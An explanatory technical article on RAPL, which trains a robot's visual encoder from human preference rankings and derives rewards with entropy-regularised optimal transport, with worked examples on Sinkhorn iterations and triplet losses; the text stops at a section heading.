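# Learning visual representations from human preference rankings and turning them into rewards with optimal transport

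## Rewards from images, human comparisons and the problem this method addresses

In robot learning, a reward is a number that a robot is trained to maximize. Writing a good reward by hand is hard, especially when the robot sees its surroundings only through a camera. One alternative is to use people's rankings of short videos to train a neural network that condenses images into short lists of numbers. The reward then depends on how closely the robot's own video, once condensed, matches videos that people ranked highly. Optimal transport measures this closeness by finding the way to rearrange one set of points into another with the least total movement. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), for robots that handle objects.

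### Two objects and a goal

One of their test tasks comes from kitchen cleaning. A robot must push two objects across a surface into a goal region, and its user wants them pushed together, not one at a time. The task runs in simulation, so the researchers can write the user's wish down as a formula, the ground-truth reward:

$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the objects' distances from the goal, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their positions. The first term penalises the larger of the two distances, and the second penalises the gap between the objects.

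A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Outside a simulator, the robot receives images rather than the values of $d_1$ and $p_1$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. An encoder is a neural network that turns such an image into a much shorter list of numbers (32 in this task), called the image's embedding. Engineers usually start with a pre-trained encoder, whose settings come from earlier training on a large image collection such as ImageNet, and tune it for the task.

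Given an encoder $\phi$, there is a simple way to get a reward from images, which is to measure how much the current image resembles the finished job. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, averaged the embeddings of the last frames of many successful demonstrations to get a goal embedding $g$, and set the reward for an image $o$ to

$$r(o) = -\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\lVert \phi(o) - g \rVert^2$$

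with $\kappa$ a scaling constant. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) uses a reward of the same form. It has a real attraction: the robot gets a signal at every step, well before it finishes anything.

To see what such a reward leaves out, suppose both objects are ten units from the goal and one unit apart, and use the total distance they still have to travel to represent how much the current image differs from the final one.

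| Moment | Total distance left | User's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | −11 |
| Pushed together, halfway there | 10 | −6 |
| One at a time, first object delivered | 10 | about −20 |
| Both delivered | 0 | −1 |

The two middle rows score the same on the progress measure but very differently on the user's reward. Pushing the objects one at a time lowers the user's reward before raising it, while the progress measure improves throughout. Tian and colleagues explain that during training, a robot that happens to push one object towards the goal is rewarded for it, because the image now looks more like the goal image.

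A progress reward mostly ignores the method, but it can favor pushing both objects at once, because that can be quicker and a robot that finishes sooner collects more reward. Whether it is quicker depends on the robot's body. In Zakka and colleagues' sweeping task, which has three pieces of debris, a long stick sweeps everything in at once, while a gripper often moves the pieces one at a time and takes more than twice as long on average. Their encoder is meant to map both strategies to a common scale of progress, so that a robot can learn from demonstrators shaped differently from itself. Ignoring the method is useful for that purpose and becomes a problem only when the user cares how the task is done.

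### Learning a reward from comparisons

A user who cannot write a formula for the reward can usually still say which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training procedure on such comparisons. They note that people can recognise behaviour they could not demonstrate, such as the motion of a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. In some domains, people also found comparing easier than giving an absolute score.

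Three processes run at once. The policy acts and trains on rewards predicted by a neural network. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and for each pair marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The neural network adjusts its predicted rewards to fit all the answers so far. A network trained on preference rankings to output rewards directly is called a direct reward model.

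Fitting it requires some account of how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring item's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the same formula by assuming that a person perceives each item's true score plus an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution, then picks the item with the higher perceived score. For video clips, Christiano and colleagues take the score to be the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. Training then adjusts the network to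 make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The formula also gives mistakes a probability near zero when the scores are far apart. People make mistakes more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

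The RAPL papers call their direct reward model "RLHF", short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Elsewhere the term means the whole procedure of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook mostly about language models, uses it in this broader sense.

The procedure takes little human time in simulation. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 700 human comparisons, which is under an hour of work at three to five seconds per answer. But *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the extended account of RAPL, reports that collecting 200 preference rankings for a single task on physical robots took about a day.

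Each answer, a choice between two clips, also carries at most one bit of information. A direct reward model that works from images has to use such answers to learn both which aspects of 150,000 pixel values matter and how to turn those aspects into a score. When there are few answers, many wrong rules fit them. If the robot's arm happened to be on the left in most of the preferred clips, a rule about the arm would fit the answers as well as a rule about the objects. RAPL uses the human answers only to learn which aspects matter, and takes its scoring rule from an older line of work.

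### Matching the features of an expert's behaviour

That older work is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert is trying to maximise a reward of the form $r(s) = w \cdot f(s)$. Here $f(s)$ is a list of known features of the situation $s$, and $w$ is a list of unknown weights saying how much each feature counts. For any policy $\pi$, let

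$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\Big]$$

be the expected total of each feature over time, with a factor $\gamma$ below one that discounts later moments. The policy's expected total reward is then just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. So if the robot's feature totals equal the expert's, the two earn the same reward whatever $w$ is. The robot can do as well as the expert without anyone ever working out the weights, and Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance even when it never recovers the expert's reward.

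The argument depends heavily on the features being known. In the pushing task, the user's reward has the required form, with two features, the distance of the lagging object and the gap between the objects, each with weight −1. Suppose instead that the only known feature is the total distance left. Consider two videos of equal length in which the objects move steadily. In the first they are pushed together, and in the second they are pushed one at a time. The average total distance left is 10 units in both, so a robot that matches this feature exactly may still push the objects separately. The average gap is 1 unit in the first video and about 5 in the second, so a robot that also had to match the first video's gap could not push them separately.

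Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that a robot can infer the wrong reward from good human input when its representation of the task differs from the person's. The person judges behaviour through their own internal representation, but the robot interprets the judgement as if it were based on the robot's. They illustrate an insufficient representation with a cleaning robot whose reward counts only the dust it collects, so its best policy is to dump dust on the floor and sweep it up again. They don't think designers can solve this by listing features more carefully, because nobody can specify in advance everything a user might care about.

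Embeddings can replace a hand-written list of features, because an encoder can extract colour, shape and arrangement directly from the image. But matching features in an embedding space works only as well as the embedding, so the difficulty becomes how to train the encoder.

### Training an encoder without asking the user

Most encoders in robotics are tuned on a proxy task, meaning one that needs no human judgement and that the designer hopes will leave useful information in the embedding. Three such tasks are common in work related to RAPL.

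Masked reconstruction hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing parts. To do this well, the embedding must preserve what the pixels look like, and the training doesn't mark any pixels as more important than others. A gap between two small objects covers few pixels compared with the table and the robot's arm. Tian and colleagues hypothesize that this is why rewards built on such an encoder fail to capture the user's preferences.

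Temporal cycle-consistency, the method behind the reward of Zakka and colleagues, trains an encoder on pairs of videos of the same task. For a frame $t$ of the first video, the method finds the nearest match in the second (strictly, a weighted average of the second video's embeddings, with most weight on the nearest). It then finds the frame of the first video closest to that match. The loss is the squared number of frames between that frame and frame $t$. The trained encoder, called a cycle-consistency encoder or TCC, gives similar embeddings to frames that show equal progress in the task, even when the videos run at different speeds.

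This kind of encoder tends to lose information that doesn't help to tell how far along the task is, such as whether the robot passed through an area the user wanted it to avoid. The training videos also all show successes, so the loss has no bad examples to compare them with and doesn't directly push good and bad ways of reaching the goal apart. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of encoder works well when the user only wants the robot to reach the goal.

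Behaviour cloning comes closest to using human input. It uses supervised learning to train a network to predict an expert's next action from an image. Tian and colleagues credit it with making an earlier transport-based robot reward succeed. However, it needs a recorded action for every frame, which ordinary video lacks, and those actions are specific to one embodiment, the physical form of the robot that performed them. The encoder also keeps only what helps predict the next action, so if the arm's position is enough, it can discard information about the objects.

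Bobu and colleagues observe that proxy tasks shift work from the user to the designer, who must find a task that happens to preserve what the user cares about. Supervising the representation directly is more likely to capture this, but it requires more human effort. The practical questions are how much, and whether rankings are an efficient use of that effort.

### The four steps of RAPL

Ran Tian, Chenfeng Xu, Masayoshi Tomizuka and Jitendra Malik of UC Berkeley, with Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed RAPL in October 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Most of its parts already existed. Other groups had used optimal transport to compare a robot's video with an expert's, and Christiano and colleagues had learned rewards from human comparisons. The new part was to use the human rankings only to train the encoder.

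1. **Rank videos.** A person watches short videos of the task, three at a time, and orders them from best to worst.
2. **Train the encoder.** Starting from a pre-trained encoder, training adjusts the embeddings until the best video of each three lies closer to the second-best than to the worst.
3. **Measure the distance to preferred videos.** With the encoder now fixed, optimal transport matches the frames of the robot's video to the frames of a video showing good behaviour, and the cost of the match measures how far apart the two are.
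4. **Train the policy.** Each frame's share of that cost, with a minus sign, becomes its reward, and reinforcement learning looks for a policy that makes the total as large as possible.

In the 2023 experiments, a program did the ranking using ground-truth rewards such as the formula for the pushing task. The extended paper of December 2024 used real people and a real robot arm. For the fourth step in those experiments, Tian and colleagues used the learned reward to rank further examples of the robot's behaviour automatically, then trained the policy directly on those synthetic rankings instead of running reinforcement learning on the hardware.

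## How optimal transport measures the distance between two videos

RAPL uses the same calculation to compare videos when it trains the encoder and when it scores the robot's behaviour. Each frame's embedding is a point in space, so a video becomes a set of points, one per frame.

*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) introduces optimal transport with an example from the mathematician Gaspard Monge. A worker with a shovel has to turn a pile of sand into a sandcastle with the least total effort, which depends on how much sand the worker moves and how far. For two videos, the sand is weight placed on the frames of the first, and the target shape is the weight on the frames of the second.

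### Frames, ground costs and the transport plan

Let the robot's video have $n$ frames with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let the preferred video have $m$ frames with embeddings $y_1, \dots, y_m$. Each video has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its frames, so a robot frame weighs $1/n$ and a preferred frame weighs $1/m$. The calculation uses only these embeddings and weights, so shuffling the frames would not change the result.

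The ground cost $C_{ij} = c(x_i, y_j)$ is the price of moving one unit of weight from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The example that Tian and colleagues give is the cosine distance,

$$c(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

A transport plan is a table $P$ with a row for each robot frame and a column for each preferred frame. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that goes from robot frame $i$ to preferred frame $j$. No entry may be negative, and the rows and columns must add up correctly:

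$$\sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{m} \ \text{ for every } j$$

The row constraint means that every robot frame sends out all its weight. The column constraint means that every preferred frame receives its full share, so the robot can't do well by resembling one easy moment of the preferred video and ignoring the rest. Among all tables that satisfy both constraints, optimal transport picks one with the smallest total cost:

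$$\min_P \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij}$$

Monge's version of the problem sends all the weight at a point to a single destination. This can fail when the videos have different lengths. If five robot frames weigh 0.20 each and four preferred frames weigh 0.25 each, some robot frames have to split their weight. Leonid Kantorovich allowed such splitting in 1942, which also turned the task into a linear program, a type of problem with reliable solution methods. Splitting is unnecessary when the two videos have the same number of frames, since Peyré and Cuturi prove that some one-to-one matching is then always optimal. Trying every matching to find it is impractical, because two videos of 70 frames have more than $10^{100}$ of them.

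### A three-frame example

Suppose the encoder gives only one number per frame, such as how far the task has progressed. The robot's three frames are at 0, 1 and 1, because the robot gets halfway and stops. The preferred video's frames are at 0, 1 and 2. Every frame has weight 1/3, and the ground cost is the absolute difference.

| Ground cost | Preferred frame at 0 | Preferred frame at 1 | Preferred frame at 2 |
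|---|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1, at 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot frame 2, at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot frame 3, at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One good plan matches frame 1 with the preferred frame at 0, frame 2 with the one at 1, and frame 3 with the one at 2. The first two matches have zero cost and the third moves a weight of 1/3 by one unit, so the total cost is 1/3. No plan can have a lower cost, because the preferred frame at 2 must receive a weight of 1/3 and the nearest robot frames are one unit away.

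More than one plan is optimal. Frames 2 and 3 are identical, so either can go to the preferred frame at 2, or each can send part of its weight there. All of these plans have a transport cost of 1/3, while the other four one-to-one matchings each have a cost of 1. The distance between the videos is the same whichever optimal plan the solver returns, but RAPL builds its per-frame rewards from the plan, so the choice of plan affects which frame is penalized.

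The column constraint matters here too. If a robot sat still at 0 for the whole video and each of its frames went to the nearest preferred frame, the cost would be zero. Under the transport constraints, its frames have to be spread across all three preferred frames, at an average cost of 1.

### When the two sets of frames do not overlap

A more familiar way to compare two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

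$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence compares the two weights at each point separately, and it is infinite if $p$ has weight at a point where $q$ has none. In the example, the divergence of the preferred video from the robot's video is infinite because the robot never reaches 2. It would still be infinite if the last preferred frame were at 1.1 or at 100, whereas the transport cost would be about 0.03 in the first case and 33 in the second.

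The problem is worse with real embeddings than in the example. Frames from two different videos almost never have exactly the same embedding, so the divergence is infinite in both directions for practically every pair of videos. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related but bounded, takes the same maximum value for every pair that doesn't overlap. Neither divergence shows whether a small change in a robot's behaviour has helped. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that this happens at the worst time, early in training, when the learner mostly visits situations the expert never visited.

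Other measures also work when the two sets of points don't overlap. One is maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of points within each set with the average similarity between the sets. Its most common form requires choosing a length scale that suits the data, and it doesn't produce a table matching frames in one video to frames in the other.

### Entropy regularisation

Instead of solving the linear program exactly, RAPL solves a smoothed version. The smoothing uses the entropy of the plan,

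$$H(P) = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} (\log P_{ij} - 1)$$

which is larger when the weight is spread over more entries of the table. The new problem is

$$\min_P \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} - \varepsilon H(P)$$

under the same row and column constraints. The entropy weight $\varepsilon$ sets how much extra transport cost the solution accepts in return for a more spread-out plan. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, exactly one plan is best.

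The idea is older than machine learning. Transport planners had noticed that real traffic spreads over more routes than the cheapest plan predicts, and they added an entropy term to their models to account for it. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, brought the method to machine learning, where its main attraction was speed. The best plan always has the form

$$P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$$

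with one unknown multiplier $u_i$ per row and one $v_j$ per column. A cheap match has a $K_{ij}$ near 1, and an expensive one has a $K_{ij}$ near 0. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the multipliers by correcting the rows and columns in turn. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the three-frame example goes as follows.

1. Compute $K$ from the ground costs. Costs of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 0.368 and 0.135.
2. Set every column multiplier $v_j$ to 1.
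3. Correct the rows by setting $u_i = \frac{1}{n} \big/ \sum_j K_{ij} v_j$. This gives 0.222, 0.192 and 0.192. Each row now sums to 1/3, but the columns sum to 0.363, 0.466 and 0.171, so the preferred frame at 2 gets only about half its share.
4. Correct the columns by setting $v_j = \frac{1}{m} \big/ \sum_i K_{ij} u_i$. This gives 0.918, 0.716 and 1.946. The columns are now right and the rows are slightly off, at 0.320, 0.340 and 0.340.
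5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the errors are negligible.

The result is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.209 & 0.062 & 0.062 \\ 0.062 & 0.136 & 0.136 \\ 0.062 & 0.136 & 0.136 \end{pmatrix}$$

Some weight now travels along pointless routes, such as from the robot's frame at 0 to the preferred frame at 2, and the transport cost rises from 0.333 to 0.581. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero these detours vanish. Peyré and Cuturi prove that the plan then approaches the most spread-out of all the cheapest plans, which in the example is

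$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/6 & 1/6 \\ 0 & 1/6 & 1/6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two identical frames at 1 now each get half the transport cost of reaching 2. An exact solver could assign all of it to either frame, and the choice would have nothing to do with the behaviour.

Tian and colleagues use the transport cost of the regularised plan, $\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij}$, as the distance between two videos. Their extended paper puts a minus sign in front of this formula, which looks like a mistake because it would make the worst-matched videos count as the closest.

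### Choosing the entropy weight

A very small $\varepsilon$ causes numerical problems. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a ground cost of 1 gives $K_{ij} = e^{-1000}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. In the example, every robot frame is at least one unit from the preferred frame at 2, so that frame's column of $K$ becomes all zeros and step 4 divides by zero. Working with the logarithms of the multipliers fixes this but makes each iteration slower. The algorithm also needs more iterations as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

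A large $\varepsilon$ causes a subtler problem. The table below gives the regularised transport cost to the preferred video from three videos: the preferred video itself, the robot's video from the example, and a video of a robot that stays at 1 throughout.

| Entropy weight $\varepsilon$ | Preferred video (0, 1, 2) | Robot's video (0, 1, 1) | Robot that stays at 1 (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
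| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.445 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.423 | 0.581 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.710 | 0.667 |
| Very large | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.667 |

The first column shows the self-distance bias. A video should be at distance zero from itself, but the entropy term moves some weight away from the perfect match, which makes the distance positive. By $\varepsilon = 3$ the order has reversed, so a perfect copy of the preferred video scores worst and the robot that never leaves the middle scores best. In the limit of large $\varepsilon$, every frame sends equal weight to every preferred frame. The transport cost is then the average distance to all of them, which is lowest for a robot that stays in the middle.

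The standard correction subtracts the self-distances. Let $W_\varepsilon(a, b)$ be the minimum of the regularised problem for videos $a$ and $b$, entropy term included. The Sinkhorn divergence is

$$S_\varepsilon(a, b) = W_\varepsilon(a, b) - \tfrac{1}{2} W_\varepsilon(a, a) - \tfrac{1}{2} W_\varepsilon(b, b)$$

For a very large $\varepsilon$, the corrected values of the three videos in the table are 0, 0.111 and 0.222, which puts them back in the right order. Zhu and colleagues say the correction matters in reinforcement learning because an uncorrected cost keeps pushing an agent to change behaviour that already matches its target. They also note that many existing methods leave the correction out. Tian and colleagues' formulas don't include it.

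Whether this does harm in practice depends on the size of $\varepsilon$ relative to the ground costs, because the plan depends only on their ratio. Cosine distances between frames of the same scene can be small. If a typical one were 0.05, an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.15 would correspond to the row for 3 in the table. Zhu and colleagues advise choosing $\varepsilon$ on the same scale as typical ground costs, but this is only a rough guide. In the example, where most costs are 0 or 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ already makes the preferred video's distance to itself larger than the true distance of the robot's video.

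Cuturi used lighter smoothing. In tests on recognising handwritten digits, setting $\varepsilon$ to about a ninth of the median ground cost usually worked best. This would change the costs in the three-frame example by less than 0.001. Smoothing had a larger effect on the digits, where the regularised costs stayed about 10% above the exact ones even when $\varepsilon$ was very small. The smoothed distance still classified the digits more accurately than the exact one, so Cuturi didn't see this gap as a defect. Some smoothing can therefore help, at least in classification, where all that matters is which images end up near each other.

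### Computing time

For two sets of $N$ points each, exact solvers take time that grows roughly as $N^3 \log N$. In 2013, Cuturi reported that a single comparison with a few hundred points could take more than a few seconds. One Sinkhorn iteration takes time proportional to $N^2$, because it passes over the $N \times N$ table once for the rows and once for the columns.

The number of iterations depends on the accuracy wanted. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that the total time can stay close to proportional to the number of entries in the cost table, $N^2$. Peyré and Cuturi report that getting within $\tau$ of the true minimum takes on the order of $N^2 \log N / \tau^3$ operations. Ten times the accuracy therefore multiplies the bound by a thousand.

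Tian and colleagues justify the Sinkhorn algorithm by saying that the exact problem is generally intractable for high-dimensional distributions. For a pair of short videos this overstates the difficulty. The size of the linear program depends on the number of frames, and the dimension of the embeddings matters only when filling in the cost table. With 100 frames per video, $N^3 \log N$ is about 4.6 million, while 100 Sinkhorn iterations at $N^2$ each come to a million. (These are growth rates, not exact operation counts, but they suggest that the saving on a single comparison is modest.)

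Entropic regularisation suits training because training requires a great many comparisons, and graphics processors can run Sinkhorn iterations for many pairs of videos at once. The regularised cost also changes smoothly as the embeddings move, whereas an exact plan can jump from one matching to another. This smoothness helps when training an encoder because the training algorithm has to work out how a small change in the embeddings would change the distance.

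### Cosine distance and the name "Wasserstein"

Tian and colleagues say they minimise the Wasserstein distance. Strictly, a transport cost is a Wasserstein distance only if its ground cost is a metric, or a power of one (with a matching root taken at the end). A metric is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

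Cosine distance fails the last two conditions. An embedding and its double point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero although they differ. For three embeddings at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two shorter steps add up to only 0.59. Zhu and colleagues therefore reserve "Wasserstein" for true metrics and use a neutral name for transport with cosine costs.

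If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the cosine distance equals half the squared straight-line distance. The square root of the exact transport cost is then a Wasserstein distance between the two sets of directions, up to a constant factor, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. RAPL doesn't need that property, since it only needs to determine which of two videos is closer to a third. Because cosine distance ignores the length of an embedding, the comparison misses anything the encoder records only in the length.

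### The ground cost decides what counts as a good match

Optimal transport relies on a separately chosen ground cost to define how different any two frames are. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of this choice with two problems that have identical weights but different cost tables, and the best plan pairs the points differently in each. In Cuturi's digit experiments, the natural ground cost was the distance between two pixels on the grid, but there is no such obvious choice for frames of a robot video.

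In the pushing task, the user wants two objects to reach the goal together. Suppose each video has three frames, taken at the start, halfway point and end. In the preferred video, the objects' total distance to the goal is 20, 10 and 0, and the gap between them stays at 1. The robot's video has the same total distances, but the robot delivers the objects one at a time, so the gap in the middle frame is 10. The ground cost is the sum of the absolute differences in whichever features the encoder keeps.

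| What the encoder keeps | One object at a time | Robot that never moves |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance left | 0 | 10 |
| Gap between the objects | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 10 |

If the encoder keeps only the distance left, pushing the objects one at a time perfectly matches the preferred video. If it keeps only the gap, a robot that does nothing is a perfect match, because its objects are always one unit apart. Optimal transport solves the problem correctly in all three rows, but only the encoder that keeps both features gives a distance that penalises both faults.

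Tian and colleagues show the same dependence with real encoders, on a simulated version of this task with a robot arm. They compared an expert's video with another preferred video and with a disliked one. Under RAPL's encoder, the plan for the preferred video had sharp peaks along the diagonal, so each frame was matched with the frame at the same point in the expert's video. The plan for the disliked video was nearly uniform. Two encoders trained without human rankings, one by cycle-consistency and one by masked reconstruction, produced blurred plans for both videos.

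Readers need both the transport plan and the ground costs to tell a good match from a bad one, because the plan shows only relative costs. Adding the same amount to every ground cost leaves the plan unchanged, so a uniform plan can mean that all the frames are equally far apart or that they are all equally close. In both cases, the entropy term selects the uniform plan, since every plan has the same transport cost when all the ground costs are equal.

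Cuturi points out that transport distances, unlike most classic distances between distributions, have a parameter, the ground cost. People usually choose it by hand. RAPL keeps the cosine formula fixed and changes the embeddings, so human rankings can change what counts as a good match only by changing the encoder.

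## How human rankings train the visual encoder

RAPL trains its encoder to agree with a person about which videos are alike. Tian and colleagues state this goal as a formal problem, then solve a much smaller version that uses a limited number of rankings instead of everything the person could have told them.

### Describing a representation by its comparisons

The robot's encoder outputs 32 numbers per image. A person's mental representation of the same image doesn't come as a list of 32 numbers, so the two can't be compared by subtraction. They can be compared through a yes-or-no question about whether object $i$ is closer to object $j$ than to object $k$. A person can answer this directly, and the encoder's answer can be calculated from its embeddings.

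Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, studied how to place objects in a space using only answers of this kind, which people give more reliably than numerical distances. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, used the same question to define a representation. For an encoder $f$ and a collection of objects $x$, the representation is the set of all triplets for which the answer is yes:

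$$S_f = \{(i, j, k) : \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert < \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_k) \rVert\}$$

Swapping $j$ and $k$ flips the answer, so $n$ objects give $n(n-1)(n-2)/2$ separate questions, which is 3 for 3 objects and 485,100 for 100. The alignment between two representations is the share of these questions that have the same answer under both.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also have an argument for why alignment should save labels. Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student through triplets, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers come out reversed in the student's own representation. Each answer then carries only

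$$1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon) \log_2 (1 - \varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. At 0.5 the answers are worthless. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back. The argument predicts that vision models with medium alignment should learn worst from a few examples, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern across 491 models, using more than 425,000 human judgements. Those were judgements of how similar two still images are. They support the idea that an aligned encoder is worth having, but they don't bear on whether preference rankings can produce one.

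Tian and colleagues carry the definition over to videos. Their objects are whole videos, and the transport cost $d$ takes the place of the straight-line distance. With $\phi_R$ for the robot's encoder and $\phi_H$ for the person's internal representation, the visual representation alignment problem is

$$\min_{\phi_R} \ \ell(S_{\phi_R}, S_{\phi_H})$$

where $\ell$ is any function that penalises disagreement between the two sets. The same $d$ appears in both, so the definition assumes that people compare videos by something like a transport cost over their own impressions of the frames.

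Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the person's representation has no known formula and the set of possible videos is infinite. Tian and colleagues therefore collect a finite sample of the person's triplets and train the encoder to agree with them.

### From a ranking to a triplet

To get a triplet, a person ranks three videos by how well the robot did. The best video, $a$, becomes the anchor. The label then asserts that the second-best, $b$, is closer to the anchor than the worst, $c$:

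$$r^*(a) > r^*(b) > r^*(c) \ \Longrightarrow\ d(a, b) < d(a, c)$$

Three videos allow three triplet comparisons, one with each video as the anchor, and this label covers one of them. By the same reasoning, with the worst video as the anchor, the second-best should be closer to it than the best is. RAPL doesn't use that comparison as a label, although it would take no extra human time. Leaving it out is defensible, since there are usually many unrelated ways to do a task badly, and a bad video makes a poor reference point. A ranking can't show whether the second-best video is closer to the best or to the worst, because it gives only the order of the videos, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

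The three-frame videos of the pushing task show how such labels affect an encoder. Three appeared earlier: the best video, one where the robot delivers the objects one at a time, and one where it never moves. In a fourth, the robot pushes the objects together but stops halfway. The user's total reward over the frames is −18 for the best video, −23 for the one that stops halfway, −32 for one at a time and −33 for no movement, so the user ranks them in that order. The table gives each video's transport distance from the best one, for encoders that keep different features.

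| What the encoder keeps | Together, stops halfway | One at a time | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance left | 3.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Gap between the objects | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both, counted equally | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Both, with the gap counted double | 3.3 | 6 | 10 |

Now suppose the user ranks the best video, the one-at-a-time video and the motionless one. The encoder must place the one-at-a-time video closer to the best video than the motionless one. The encoder that keeps only the gap fails, but the encoder that keeps only the distance left passes easily. So this ranking alone doesn't teach the robot that the user wants the objects together. A ranking of the best video, the one that stops halfway and the one-at-a-time video does, because the distance-only encoder orders those videos incorrectly.

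The encoder that weights both features equally also gets it wrong, by a small margin. To satisfy both labels, the encoder must weight the gap about 1.1 to 3.3 times as heavily as the distance. Rankings can therefore affect how much weight the encoder gives a feature, as well as whether it keeps the feature.

### The training step

Counting the triplets on which the encoder and the person agree gives a poor training signal. The count stays the same under small changes to the encoder and then jumps when one triplet flips. RAPL replaces it with a smooth probability, using the Bradley-Terry formula with closeness to the anchor as the score:

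$$P = \frac{e^{-d(a,b)}}{e^{-d(a,b)} + e^{-d(a,c)}}$$

One step of training then goes as follows.

1. Draw a ranked triplet and pass every frame of its three videos through the encoder.
2. Compute the transport distance from the anchor to the second-best video and from the anchor to the worst.
3. Put the two distances into the formula to get the probability that the encoder assigns to the person's answer.
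4. Take the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss.
5. Adjust the encoder slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the two distances are 0.2 and 0.9. The probability is $e^{-0.2}/(e^{-0.2} + e^{-0.9}) = 0.67$ and the loss is 0.40. Training can lower the loss by about 0.0033 by either shrinking the first distance or growing the second by 0.01. The effect is the same because the loss depends only on the difference between the distances. If the distances were swapped, the loss would be 1.10 and the same change would lower it by twice as much, so training adjusts the encoder most on the triplets it gets wrong.

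The adjustment passes back through the Sinkhorn iterations to the embeddings of individual frames. Broadly, it moves two frames' embeddings closer together if the transport plan matches them between the best and second-best videos, and farther apart if the plan matches them between the best and worst.

The formula has no scale factor in front of the distances, which limits the probabilities it can produce. A transport cost is a weighted average of ground costs, so with cosine distance it always lies between 0 and 2. The widest possible gap, with the second-best video at 0 and the worst at 2, gives a probability of only $1/(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.88$, so even a perfect encoder assigns the wrong answer a probability of at least 12%. Distances of 0.02 and 0.09, which are plausible for frames of the same scene, give 0.52, barely above chance, although the encoder has the order right and the second distance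 is more than four times the first.

A ceiling like this can be reasonable. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability at 95%. But they chose the 10% to describe human error, whereas the 88% ceiling here follows from the range of the cosine. Because of this ceiling, the loss never falls below about 0.13, so training keeps stretching the distances in triplets that the encoder already orders correctly. Multiplying the distances by ten would almost remove the ceiling and raise the probability in the first example to 0.999. The printed equations don't include such a factor, though a working implementation may well do so.

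### Two slips in the printed equations

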